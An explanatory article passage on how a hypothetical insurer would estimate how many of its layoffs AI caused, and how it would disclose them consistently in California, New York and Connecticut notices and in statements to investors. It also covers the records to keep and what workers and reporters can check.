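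Counting the jobs lost to AI is harder when 150 people all do the same work, because nobody can say which of them the software replaced. The insurer would have to estimate the number from its workload. Suppose each handler processes 20 claims a week, so the office handles 3,000. If falling sales reduce the total to 2,100, the office needs 105 people. If software then handles 300 of those claims, it needs only 90. By this estimate, the insurer cut 45 jobs because of sales and 15 because of AI.

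AI's share of the job cuts can change depending on whether the insurer calculates the effect of the software or of falling sales first. The software handles one claim in seven. If the insurer applies that rate to the 3,000 claims it had before sales fell, the software accounts for about 429 claims, or the work of about 21 people, and falling sales account for the other 39 job cuts. Calculating the software's effect first raises AI's share from 25% to about 36%, which could affect whether the insurer thinks it has to disclose anything in California. Both methods are reasonable. The insurer should choose one before it knows which answer it would prefer, and record why.

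To support its answers in all three states, the insurer would need records of:

- how many people were based at the site when each notice was due, with their hours and start dates;
- what each eliminated job involved, and who or what does the work now;
- sales and claims figures, and the estimate of how many jobs it would have cut without AI;
- when managers approved the cuts, and when they chose, bought and started using the software;
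- what the company told investors and staff about the layoff.

The first item matters because a few part-time or remote workers can decide whether a rule applies. The law firm Poyner Spruill advises employers to keep up-to-date records of where everyone works, including remote and hybrid staff. Records of the reasons for the cuts, made at the time of the decision, will be much more convincing than an explanation written after someone complains. Michael Goldfarb told Giella that he wants a person to make the final decision on any dismissal and document the reason, and that practice would help here too.

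Good records can also hurt an employer. If they include a presentation in which someone promised that software would replace 60 claims handlers, the employer would have trouble explaining to California's Labor Commissioner why the notice didn't mention the software.

### When a notice and a statement to investors disagree

Suppose the insurer is publicly traded and tells investors that AI allowed it to cut 60 claims jobs, but its California notice attributes only 15 of them to AI. Unless it can explain the difference, one of the statements is misleading.

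If the notice is right, the insurer has exaggerated AI's role to investors, which is AI-washing. Federal securities law prohibits misleading statements about matters important to investors, and the insurer's statement could be one. The 60 jobs are a tenth of the company's workforce. Investors would probably value savings from better software more than cuts forced by a loss of customers, since the software could keep saving money when sales recover.

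If the statement to investors is right, the notice understates the number of jobs lost to AI. A union could take both documents to the Labor Commissioner. In New York, the insurer might also have to explain why it left the box empty. But the states' sanctions for a wrong answer are weak or uncertain, and a claim by investors who lost money could cost far more. Exaggerating AI's role to investors may therefore be riskier for the insurer than understating it to a state.

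A company's statements to investors and to the states don't have to match word for word. An insurer that cuts jobs to pay for AI equipment could tell investors that, answer yes in Connecticut, and send California an ordinary notice, and all three statements would be true. Vague claims such as "AI-driven restructuring" are risky because investors may take them to mean that software is doing the work. Telling both investors and the states that "AI will take over the work of 15 of these 60 people" would avoid most of the problem.

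### What workers and reporters can check

A reporter in California could realistically read every notice. According to Money Tracker Daily's *California Layoffs (WARN Notices)* (2026), which uses EDD's twice-weekly data, the state processed 622 notices covering 32,963 workers from 1 July to 30 November 2026, or about 28 notices a week. The tracker gives the company, county, number of workers and type of event, so a reporter would need the notice itself to learn the cause. Any affected worker could provide a copy.

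New York's labor department can check an employer's calculations. The notice it receives must give each worker's job title, location and full-time or part-time status, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *New York State Issues New Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*. Workers can make a rougher check by counting how many colleagues are leaving and how many are staying. If the insurer has sent no notice for the third layoff, they should also ask whether it has closed the whole claims team.

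The cause is harder to check, but outsiders have some evidence. Insurers report their premiums to state regulators, so a reporter can see whether sales fell. If the insurer soon advertises for claims handlers in another city, it has probably moved the work instead of automating it. Software companies often announce their customers, and an announcement may include when the insurer started using a system and for what. Former colleagues can say how routine claims are approved now. If sales are steady, the insurer isn't hiring, and software is approving the claims, a reporter has reason to question a notice that attributes the layoff to falling sales.

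### Where the rules differ most

All three rules cover other technology as well as AI. They leave the employer to judge what caused the layoff, with little risk of a penalty for a wrong answer.

The three states' rules differ most in what people would learn from a truthful answer. If AI replaces 15 of the 60 workers being laid off, New York would get a ticked box and a type of technology for the whole layoff, and Connecticut would get a "yes". California and the workers would get the number 15, the occupation of those 15 and the tasks the software is taking over. But if the insurer decided that 15 was not a substantial part of 60, California would learn less than either of the other states.
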